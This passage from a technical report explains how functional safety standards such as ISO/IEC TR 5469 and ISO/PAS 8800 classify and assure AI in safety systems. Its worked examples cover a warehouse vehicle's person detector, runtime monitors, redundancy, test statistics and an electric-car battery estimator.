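IEC (2026) also lists new requirements on how independent safety assessors must be. Part 3 now includes requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before, and for offline support tools, which are programs that developers use but that do not run in the finished product.

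### Three roles for AI

TR 5469 covers three combinations of AI and safety functions, and all three are possible for the warehouse vehicle. AI camera software can trigger the stop as part of the safety function, a conventional laser scanner can provide the safety function for a vehicle that AI steers, or engineers can use AI to write the safety function's code or tests.

The report then grades the AI on two scales. Usage levels, from A1 to D, express how directly the AI affects the safety function:

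| Level | What the AI does | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | Camera software orders the stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | Software looks for signs of wear in the brakes and alerts a mechanic |
| B1 | Helps only with development, and the function developed with it can decide automatically | AI writes the code that decides when to stop |
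| B2 | Helps only with development, with no automated decision-making by the function | AI suggests tests |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI chooses routes and so changes how often people get in the way |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour | AI on a separate computer counts pallets |

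Safety can depend heavily or only slightly on a diagnostic tool at level A2. Mistakes by brake-monitoring software matter much more if mechanics skip inspections when it raises no alarm than if they inspect the brakes every week anyway.

Technology classes describe how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties needed for safety. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. This class includes a simple formula whose values an engineer sets by hand, and a rule that an engineer extracts from a trained model, understands and verifies. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, no known methods achieve that reduction.

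One component can contain elements from several classes. The program libraries under a neural network are often class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. A certificate for the libraries therefore does not determine the class of the network.

Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the ISO/IEC table that combines the two scales. In simplified form, it comes to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
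|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts plus additional requirements suited to the level | No suitable set of requirements is known | Offline only |
| D | Apply the concepts of existing standards | The same | The same | Online learning possible |

Class III is acceptable at level D because the protection does not depend on the AI. The engineers instead have to prove that the AI cannot interfere with the protection, for instance that the pallet counter cannot slow down the computer that controls the brakes.

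In offline learning, developers train the model beforehand and leave it unchanged in use. In online learning, the model keeps changing while it works, so its behaviour drifts away from what the developers tested. Under the limit, the manufacturer can still retrain its detector on new pictures, test it again and install the new version, but it cannot let each vehicle adjust its own detector every night.

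### Three designs for the warehouse vehicle

The manufacturer is considering three designs:

| Design | Usage level | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects people and orders the stop | A1 | II at best |
| A laser scanner orders the stop; AI plans routes | C | I for a conventional search program, II for a learned planner |
| Engineers use AI only to generate test cases | B2 | II |

**AI orders the stop.** The AI makes the safety decision without human confirmation, so the level is A1. The network has too many parameters for anyone to understand and verify, which rules out class I. The manufacturer can argue for class II, because it can define properties such as the share of people missed at each light level, measure them and retrain the model. It would also have to show that these methods achieve the necessary risk reduction.

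The class describes whether suitable methods exist, so Class II would not mean that the detector is safe. A detector can still fail the tests that those methods require, as this one does with wheelchair users.

**A scanner triggers the stop and AI plans the routes.** The planner is outside the safety function, but it fits level C better than level D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a route planner does this. If the planner starts sending the vehicle past the packing tables because that is the shortest way to the loading bay, the vehicle might meet 60 people a shift instead of 10. The scanner is as reliable as before, but it cannot prevent a collision with someone who steps out within the braking distance. Six times as many encounters could mean about six times as many of these collisions.

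Under level C, the planner is also not allowed to learn while in use, which is a drawback because warehouse traffic changes from week to week. The manufacturer could try to qualify for level D by limiting what the planner can do. Conventional software could keep the vehicle out of the packing area and cap its speed, and the team could base the scanner's requirements on the busiest remaining route. The planner could then learn without making the risk worse than the team had assumed.

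The planner's class depends on how it works. A program that searches a map using hand-written rules can be class I, even if it is sold as AI. Nolte and colleagues complain that the definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989 is broad enough to include ordinary rule-based software. The scheme still works well for such software, because the existing standards apply to class I.

**AI generates test cases.** A conventional scanner protects people, and engineers use a language model to propose tests for it, such as "a person walks out from behind a pallet while the vehicle turns". The AI is only a development tool, so the level is B1 or B2. The wording that separates these levels is hard to apply here because the finished scanner does make decisions automatically. B2 fits better because the AI did not write any of the software that makes those decisions. If it had, the level would be B1.

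A bad test generator can leave a fault in the scanner undiscovered, though it cannot introduce one. If it never proposes a test with a crouching person, the scanner may pass every test and still fail to detect someone crouching. The engineers should therefore use its tests only to supplement their own, and should decide for themselves what counts as a pass. Because they can review each proposed test and measure what the full set covers, class II is a reasonable choice.

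The offline limit also applies at this level, and developers can easily break it by accident, because the supplier of a cloud service may change the model without notice. The railway draft recommends recording the versions of such tools and considering local copies. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 has requirements for support tools, including testing tools (IEC, 2010). The draft of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex of requirements on how far developers can trust these tools.

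### Where the scheme depends on judgement

Whether the camera may order the stop depends on whether it falls in class II or class III, and TR 5469 gives no test for telling them apart. Its definitions are consistent with arguments for either class. One engineer could argue for class II because the aisles are indoors and well lit, the vehicle is slow, and the team can test every common posture. A colleague could argue for class III because nobody can list all the ways a person might look to a camera, such as half hidden by plastic wrap or carrying a box in front of their face, so nobody knows what the tests leave out.

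The class may also depend on the SIL. Class II requires methods that achieve the "necessary" risk reduction, and SIL 3 requires more risk reduction than SIL 1. The same detector could reasonably be class II for a light, slow vehicle and class III for a heavy, fast one. The class can also change over time, because class III means that no methods were known when ISO/IEC published the report in January 2024. A team should therefore record the SIL and the date with the class.

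Assigning a usage level also takes judgement. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed an AI system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. It estimates the rate of a leak, forecasts how the gas will spread and shows operators how certain the forecast is. A separate conventional system shuts down refuelling automatically if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The researchers assigned the AI to level D because it is independent of the shutdown system.

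But the forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, so if it works, it lowers the demand rate. An overly optimistic forecast could raise the rate if operators wait because of it. Both effects match ISO/IEC's example of level C. Level C seems the better choice because level D requires that the AI has no impact on the safety function, although Flehmig and colleagues fairly point out that the shutdown works the same way whatever the AI predicts. Choosing level C would rule out online learning, which they mention as an advantage of level D.

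The difference could become dangerous if someone relied on the forecast to save money. In the port example, the shutdown could fail at most once in 500 demands. If the forecast reduced flammable clouds from one in 10 years to one in 100, the port could meet its target with a shutdown that fails once in 50 demands, so SIL 1 would appear to be enough. If the port bought this cheaper shutdown and the forecasts later got worse, flammable clouds would return to their original rate, and the shutdown would fail to stop one once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000. The AI would then be performing part of the safety function, and neither C nor D would be an accurate label.

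ISO/IEC describe both the scheme and its table as examples. The table is less detailed than its six levels suggest, because the entries for A1 and C are identical. According to a note, the additional class II requirements differ by level, but readers have to work out how much more A1 requires than C from the literature review and worked examples in the rest of the report. Flehmig and colleagues, who tried to follow it, describe it as an initial guide that leaves gaps.

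This example will matter much more if the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps the draft scope, because the class will then determine whether the standard covers a piece of software at all. A manufacturer whose product depends on the classification has an incentive to choose class II, so an assessor from outside the project should decide. The manufacturer should give the assessor a written list of the properties the detector needs, with the method for showing each one and any evidence against it. If the assessor and the team still disagree, the manufacturer should treat the detector as class III and have the scanner trigger the stop.

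## Designing and testing a safety function that contains AI

Suppose the assessor accepts that the warehouse vehicle's detection software belongs to class II, so that additional methods could make it safe enough to trigger the stop. The manufacturer still has to choose those methods and decide what results would be good enough. TR 5469 outlines a procedure for this and describes several designs that limit the danger when the software is wrong.

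### From properties to acceptance criteria

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides the making and running of an AI system into three stages under its "three-stage realization principle". Data acquisition covers the inputs and training data. In knowledge induction, developers turn data and human knowledge into a model, mostly by training it. In processing, the model turns new inputs into outputs. For the vehicle, this means collecting and labelling pictures, training the detector, and running it in the aisles. The stages, which are not a life cycle, are meant to bring data into the safety analysis, because a gap in the pictures can be as dangerous as a fault in the code.

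At each stage, the team works from a property that safety requires to a result it can check:

| Step | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Desirable property | The detector keeps working when the warehouse differs from the training pictures |
| Topic | Low light |
| Method | Test with people at several light levels, and measure image brightness during use |
| Acceptance criterion | No misses in 2,995 encounters at 200 lux; the vehicle starts braking within 0.2 seconds if the image gets darker |
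| Overall argument | The vehicle does not run where the detector is unreliable |

The overall argument has to be consistent with a general principle for accepting risk, such as reducing risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. ISO/IEC suggest presenting the argument as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

An annex applies the procedure to a very similar machine, a driverless platform that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates distances from camera images, and conventional software checks those estimates and triggers the stop. This network does not have to recognise people, so in principle the platform could stop for a wheelchair even if the network had not learned what one looks like.

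The annex is less helpful on acceptance criteria. It identifies 12 combinations of property and stage that need analysis but works through only one, verifiability at the processing stage. The criteria for that combination include "test plans" and "pixel level KPIs" (key performance indicators), but no numbers. The annex then states that the same analysis applies to the other properties and concludes that the network is class II. The manufacturer can use the annex's questions but cannot cite the example as evidence that its own detector is class II.

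### Choosing what to test

A model cannot learn what is missing from its training data, and tests will not reveal the resulting weaknesses unless they cover them. ISO/IEC therefore want test data to be based on the hazard analysis. The team should check whether every dangerous scenario appears in the data, whether the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, whether there are enough varied examples, and whether results stay stable when an input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant.

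The number of test combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Five postures, four light levels, six types of clothing and five degrees of obstruction make 600 combinations. The team could instead cover every pair of values from different conditions at least once, which takes at least 30 combinations. These pairwise tests would include someone crouching in dim light and someone crouching in dark clothes, but might not include someone crouching in dim light in dark clothes. If the hazard analysis suggests that this combination is dangerous, the team should add it by hand.

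Simulation can supply cases that are too dangerous to stage, such as a person falling in front of the vehicle. The team first has to show that the simulator is realistic enough by running some of the same scenarios in a real aisle. It also has to repeat the full set of tests after retraining. Engineers can usually check separate safety measures in conventional software one at a time, but training a neural network on new wheelchair pictures might also change how well it detects people standing up.

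### A monitor with a conventional back-up

ISO/IEC prefer an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. In one such design, a monitor checks the running AI and switches to a conventional back-up if something looks wrong. For the vehicle, the back-up could simply brake and cut the power.

A monitor can check the input, the output or the values inside the network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on software that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One used position data to reject images taken outside the planned approach path. Another rejected images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. Without monitors, the software was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic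 images. With all three, undetected wrong results fell to 10.5% of all images, but the monitors also rejected correct results on 31.1% of images.

The monitors rejected 48% of the wrong results but also 39% of the correct ones, so much of the reduction in errors came from using fewer images. Of the results they accepted, 17.7% were wrong. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at its original 20.2%, so the monitors were only slightly better than chance at picking out errors. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, rejecting about 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the correct ones.

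The results differed on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. With the mildest random noise, the image-quality monitor rejected every wrong result but also nearly every correct one. With moderate blur resembling frosted glass, the software was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors in this test still let through errors on 27.5%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems. Unlike a landing aircraft, a warehouse vehicle can stop when its monitor rejects an image, but constant stops would tempt a supervisor to switch the detection off.

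A monitor can do better if its developers train it on the specific failure that matters. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor to predict when a detector has missed a person. They set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images it accepted, the share of people found rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. The monitor helped less in conditions it had not learned from, which is where a vehicle would most need it. The share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather, and from 29.1% to 34.2% across six types of unfamiliar image, including drawings and tattoos. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this.

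Another approach is to write a rule that the AI's output must obey and use a monitor to detect violations. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) used the rule that a pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult simulated drives, with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

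The samples are small, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of drives. At that rate, a vehicle making 50 trips a shift would stop needlessly almost twice per shift. Yang and Wang also counted a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checked, so a high detection rate was partly built into the test.

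The monitor missed two cases in which the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, because its rule did not cover this error. The researchers propose a new rule that no true pedestrian may be labelled a statue. To apply it, the monitor must have information about which objects are truly pedestrians. A simulator provides this, but on the road the monitor would need another source.

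An alarm also has to come in time. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to decide, the vehicle needs 3 metres, and it will hit someone standing 2.5 metres away even though the monitor worked. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response and a deadline for every condition a monitor checks. It also lists ways monitors fail, including incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds and so many alerts that people stop reacting to them.

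### A supervisor that limits the output

A supervisor confines the AI's commands to a range that is safe whether or not the AI has made a mistake, so it does not need to detect mistakes. Suppose AI sets a vehicle's speed. If the nearest obstacle is *d* metres away and the brakes slow the vehicle by *a* metres per second every second, the vehicle can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2*ad*), ignoring reaction time. With *a* = 1, the limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, and 1 metre per second at half a metre. Conventional software can enforce this limit whatever speed the AI outputs and whatever the cause of a mistake.

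The speed limit can be unsafe if it is calculated from a wrong braking or distance figure. If a heavy load halves the braking to 0.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s, but the supervisor still calculates 2 metres. If the distance comes from the same camera software that misses people, the supervisor will allow full speed towards someone the software has missed. The distance should therefore come from another sensor, such as a laser scanner, and the braking figure should be for the heaviest load on the worst floor.

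ISO/IEC warn that overly simple limits can restrict the AI so much that it only imitates the limiter, and the manufacturer might as well use the limiter alone. This design works for a program that chooses speeds or routes, but it does little for a person detector, because the detector's dangerous output, "nobody there", is also its correct output most of the time.

### Diverse redundancy

The manufacturer could also combine the results of several detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of wheelchair users, and the vehicle stops when either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 2,500 encounters. But if both were trained on the same 50,000 pictures, of which 40 show wheelchairs, they will probably miss many of the same people. If the second detector misses half of the people the first one misses, both will miss the same person once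 in 100 encounters, which is only half the miss rate of one detector.

Redundant components therefore need to be diverse. ISO/IEC suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, among other methods. For the vehicle, a different type of sensor is probably the most useful, because a laser scanner measures distance and shares no training pictures with the camera. But a loose sheet of plastic wrap could still cover both sensors. The developers have to look for such common causes of failure instead of assuming that different designs fail independently.

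Designers also have to decide what happens when the detectors disagree. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, a majority of independent AI systems must confirm each object in a safety zone before the vehicle's software combines their results. A critical disagreement raises a safety flag. Majority voting reduces false alarms, but it could be dangerous in a protective stop, because two detectors that miss a person would outvote one that detects the person.

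Suppose three unrelated detectors each miss 2% of people and each give a false alarm in 1% of empty aisles:

| Rule for stopping | People missed | False stops in empty aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector reports a person | 1 in 125,000 | 3% |
| At least two report a person | About 1 in 840 | 0.03% |

The manufacturer could combine the rules by slowing the vehicle when one detector reports a person and stopping it when two do, as long as the lower speed is harmless.

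### Why a human supervisor can add risk

A person put in charge of the AI may override it when it is acting safely. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it is going unusually slowly, without noticing the black ice that made it slow down. In the warehouse, a remote operator might see a vehicle waiting in an apparently empty aisle and order it to continue, unaware that someone is kneeling behind a pallet.

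The operator may also react too late, because a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second covers 2 metres before most people have understood an alarm and pressed a button. If the monitor raises false alarms all day, the operator will get used to dismissing them. ISO/IEC mention simulations that show a supervisor the likely outcome of each choice, which could help with slow decisions such as closing an aisle. People should be able to stop the vehicle at any time, but someone should have to check the aisle before it restarts.

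### What testing alone can show

The original detector missed 19 people in 8,200 tests. Suppose the manufacturer retrains it and wants to show that it now misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no misses in *n* independent encounters would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So after 2,995 encounters with no misses, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the target miss rate gives nearly the same number of encounters. If the detector misses one person, the manufacturer needs about 4,740 encounters in total for the same confidence, and it should decide before starting whether to allow this extension.

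The encounters have to be independent. A video of one person walking past may have 200 frames, but it is one encounter. Thirty volunteers who each walk past 100 times provide fewer than 3,000 independent encounters, because each has the same build and probably the same clothes every time. The result also applies only to the mix of people in the test. To make the same claim about wheelchair users, the manufacturer needs 2,995 encounters with them. If they make up 1 in 200 of the people in the aisles, collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 600,000 encounters in total, so the manufacturer has to stage the tests.

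Even a perfect result falls far short of what a safety function needs. If the vehicle meets two people an hour, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 0.002 misses an hour. That is 2,000 times the limit for safety integrity level 2, which is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a detector meets this limit, the manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, this would take one vehicle 342 years, or 100 vehicles almost three and a half years. The testing would have to start again if the detector were retrained.

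The manufacturer therefore has to base part of the safety argument on the system's architecture. Suppose the vehicle also has a laser scanner, and either device can stop it. If the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, the scanner misses fewer than 1 in 2,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person less than once in 2 million encounters. At two encounters an hour, that meets the ceiling of one per million hours. The manufacturer could show the two rates with about 9,000 failure-free encounters instead of 6 million, although confidence in both claims together would be only about 90%.

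The safety argument then depends mostly on the claim that the two devices' misses are unrelated. If something hides a person from both devices in 1 encounter in 100,000, the vehicle misses people 20 times as often as the ceiling allows. Nine thousand encounters would probably include no such case, so the team has to search for common causes through analysis and targeted tests. A scanner with its own evidence under IEC 61508 makes the argument less dependent on the camera.

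*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how a system can meet a strict target even if its AI meets only a modest one. In the paper's example, an AI looks for no-entry signs in camera images while an aircraft is taxiing. The system's target is to fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It takes 12 images and confirms the sign if the AI finds it in at least six. If errors in different images are independent, the AI can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and the system will still meet its target. Pai sets the AI's limit at 10% to leave a margin, and calculates that 26,393 independent, representative samples would be enough to estimate the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

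If each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss, the system would fail to confirm about 1 sign in 20,000. But if glare that hid the sign in one image always hid it in all 12, the system would fail 1 time in 10. Pai defends the independence assumption for his example, but the vehicle's manufacturer should not copy it without checking, because 12 consecutive images of someone crouching behind a pallet are nearly identical. The manufacturer should measure how often misses occur in runs and, if they do, count whole encounters rather than single images.

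### When the warehouse differs from the tests

All these figures depend on the people and conditions in the tests being similar enough to those in the warehouse. Suppose the new detector passes 2,995 encounters in bright aisles. In one customer's warehouse, 5% of encounters are under a failing lamp, where the detector misses 4% of people. Those encounters alone produce 2 misses per 1,000 encounters overall, twice the rate the test seemed to rule out. More tests in bright aisles would raise the manufacturer's confidence without making the vehicle safer.

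The difference can also develop later. In data drift, the inputs move away from those in the training data, for example because staff start wearing winter coats or a technician fits a new type of camera. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. ISO/IEC give the example of a machine that now runs faster, so a distance that used to be safe no longer is. Their definition adds that the distribution of inputs changes too, but in their example it does not. A monitor that checks only for unusual images would therefore miss this kind of drift.

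ISO/IEC recommend recording data during operation and feeding incidents back into the tests. Accident reports are not enough, because most people the camera misses step aside and nobody reports anything. The vehicle can provide better data by saving the image whenever the scanner detects an obstacle but the camera software detects no person. An engineer can then check the image. If its contract lets it collect these images, the manufacturer could estimate the camera's miss rate in each warehouse every month. The estimate would still leave out people whom both devices missed.

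If the miss rate rises, the manufacturer should restrict where the vehicle runs while the detector is retrained. Updates carry risks too, including an installation that fails halfway, so ISO/IEC want developers to plan from the earliest stages of design how they will assess and install them.

### What explanations can add to the evidence

If engineers could fully explain how a network behaves, they could assess it much as they assess conventional software. But for a large image network, they usually get only a partial explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of a picture that influenced the result.

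Partial explanations can help engineers find faults, if the vehicle saved the image, and can reveal gaps in the training data. But according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify its safety, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. ISO/IEC also describe explanations of black-box models as always incomplete. How correct these explanations are depends on the method, the example and the training data.

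For example, 500 heat maps might all highlight the person in the picture. They would show what influenced those 500 results, but not how the detector will respond to its first image of someone carrying a mirror. If the heat maps highlighted the yellow floor markings instead, that would be a serious warning, because the detector might have learned that people stand near yellow lines. The engineers could then test the detector with people on a plain floor. An explanation is therefore better at casting doubt on a safety claim than at supporting one, and the follow-up test is stronger evidence than the heat map.

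### Putting the assurance case together

An assurance case connects each claim about safety to the evidence for it, with an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, which adds "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. The team has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Part of the vehicle's case might look like this:

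| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 at 200 lux | 2,995 encounters with no misses | All the volunteers wore reflective vests | Repeat the tests in ordinary clothes |
| The vehicle stops when the image is too dark | Timed tests in dimmed aisles | A greasy lens blurs the image without darkening it | Add a sharpness check and test it |
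| The camera and scanner do not miss the same people | Analysis of common causes; targeted tests | Loose plastic wrap can cover both | Mount them apart and test again |
| The test results apply to this warehouse | Monthly comparison with field images | No images come from the night shift | Collect some under supervision before allowing night use |

It is harder to know whether the list of claims is complete. Chen and colleagues divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then examine each part under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "people", for example, the team working on the vehicle might consider who cleans the lens. The checklist makes the team less likely to forget a hazard, but it cannot reveal one that nobody on the team can imagine.

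Many teams draw their assurance cases in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller ones and links them to evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that the notation gives little guidance on how to judge the evidence, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. The vehicle's team should start its case before testing, while a defeater can still change the design, and ask someone outside the project to look for more defeaters. If nobody has answered the night-shift defeater by the delivery date, the vehicle should run only during the day.

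## Meeting safety requirements in road vehicles and other sectors

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so the warehouse vehicle's manufacturer has to set its own acceptance criteria. Carmakers can use a more specific ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and it has a clause on conformity, so a carmaker can claim to meet it.

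ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Developers must still build an assurance argument for their own system and turn general aims into verifiable requirements.

### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable that stops a car from braking for a pedestrian. ISO 21448 deals with insufficient performance without any fault, such as when low sun blinds a working camera.

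PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It draws on ISO 26262 for faults, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts a pedestrian detector, and on ISO 21448 for shortcomings such as a detector that misses people with umbrellas because its training pictures showed none. PAS 8800 also covers some AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on the car sensing its surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

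Inside the car, PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system as a whole, as Skoglund, Warg and colleagues explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). ISO 26262 still covers conventional components, even those that are part of the AI system, such as a hand-written program that resizes images for a neural network.

ISO 26262 has its own integrity levels, called ASILs, from A to D. Developers rate each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure (how often the situation arises, 1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). In the table that Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues reproduce in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the level depends only on the sum of the three ratings. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum gets the label QM ("quality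 management") instead of an ASIL.

Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn that developers often treat QM components as harmless. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The software misclassifies a road beside the motorway as the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. Severity, exposure and controllability are each 2, so the sum is 6 and the rating is QM. But ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, no matter how rarely the situation arises.

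The QM rating could also easily change. A driver with both hands off the wheel might react too late, and raising the controllability rating from 2 to 3 would be enough to make the hazard ASIL A.

### The AI safety life cycle

PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which the carmaker does for the whole vehicle under the other two standards. After that, the work on the AI system runs roughly like this:

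1. Take over the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers have allocated to the AI system, and start the assurance argument.
2. Refine them into requirements on the AI's behaviour. The team considers what inputs the AI might receive, which properties safety needs, and where the AI is known to be weak.
3. Choose the type of AI, the architecture and the development methods. The team might add a second sensor at this stage.
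4. Specify, collect and check the data. Each AI safety requirement should have a link to the matching data requirements, and the reverse. If a detector has to work equally well on wet and dry roads, the dataset needs enough wet roads. If someone later deletes those pictures, the link shows which safety requirement has lost its support.
5. Verify that the AI system meets its requirements on its own, then validate that it does its job safely in the vehicle.
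6. Analyse the errors. The cause may be in the requirements, the data or the model, and each needs a different remedy.
7. Monitor the system on the road, respond to unacceptable risks, and approve any modified AI again before it goes back into use.

Teams repeat these steps and can return the work to the vehicle's designers if a result is bad. For example, if the teams cannot collect enough pictures of snow, the designers can switch the function off in snow or add a sensor that does not depend on the camera.

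### From one sentence to nine requirements

Abbaspour and colleagues work through the second step for the motorway software. They start with a requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensing to make sure it is where the feature is allowed. No engineer could test that sentence as it stands. They derive nine requirements from it, including these:

| Starting point | Derived requirement |
|---|---|
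| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% when GPS is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or there is light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | At least 99% correct in ordinary conditions, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by no more than 2% between types of area and between wet and dry roads |
| Safety analysis | The software updates its confidence at least five times a second; below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds |
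| Known weaknesses | If the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h |
| Measures in the car | If confidence stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, the car limits its speed and alerts the driver |
| Measures outside the car | Without a map update every 24 hours, the car does not drive itself unless a stored map passes a check |

The thresholds are illustrations, and some would need more work. At five classifications a second, ten hours produce 180,000 classifications. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one error in that time. The limit of one may refer to a whole episode, in which case the requirement has to define an episode. The two confidence thresholds also overlap. If both refer to the same score, the car will already have requested a safe state at 0.80, so the rule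 for 0.75 will have no effect. Precise numbers make such mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to check the requirements against each other.

The requirements also have to fit the target for the whole vehicle, such as the paper's example of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would meet the target only if no more than 1 in 1,000 of these mistakes led to an undesired event, and the carmaker would need evidence for that figure. If tests showed too much risk, Abbaspour and colleagues would tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. A higher threshold helps only if the software has low confidence in its false classifications.

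*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's target down into error rates for the AI. According to the paper, this has not been done for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person has to take over on request.

Others find the methods too vague. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) notes that PAS 8800 has no specific procedure for verifying the low-level calculations that chips perform for a model. In training slides, the safety consultancy exida (2025) warns that it can be unclear how to meet the data requirements. The firm recommends identifying the factors that affect the model's behaviour, then checking that the training and test data cover their full range. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies PAS 8800 to an object detector, but leaves out some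 requirements.

DIN lists a planned ISO report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, on which work began in June 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of an International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms, and Part 2 will set requirements for any type of AI. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning. ISO is also revising ISO 26262 and had a new working draft of the standard's vocabulary in March 2026.

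### Testing an AI estimate of battery charge

An electric car has to estimate how full its battery is. If the battery is half full and the estimate is 30%, the charger may try to add 70% and overcharge it. This can overheat the cells and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, in which the heat causes the cells to produce more heat. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, used this problem to work out how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with PAS 8800.

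In one proposed design, an AI model estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature. A simple conventional monitor, or "safety cage", checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The carmaker can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and the model under PAS 8800. Unless the monitor catches every dangerous type of failure, some of the safety requirements still apply to the model. According to the proposal's analysis, some do, such as dealing with a signal that sticks at a plausible value.

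Skoglund and colleagues tested the model without the monitor. They used a neural network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion battery. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings, scaled to between 0 and 1. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and the researchers fixed one bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of each input, a total of 372 combinations, and compared the estimates with those from undisturbed readings.

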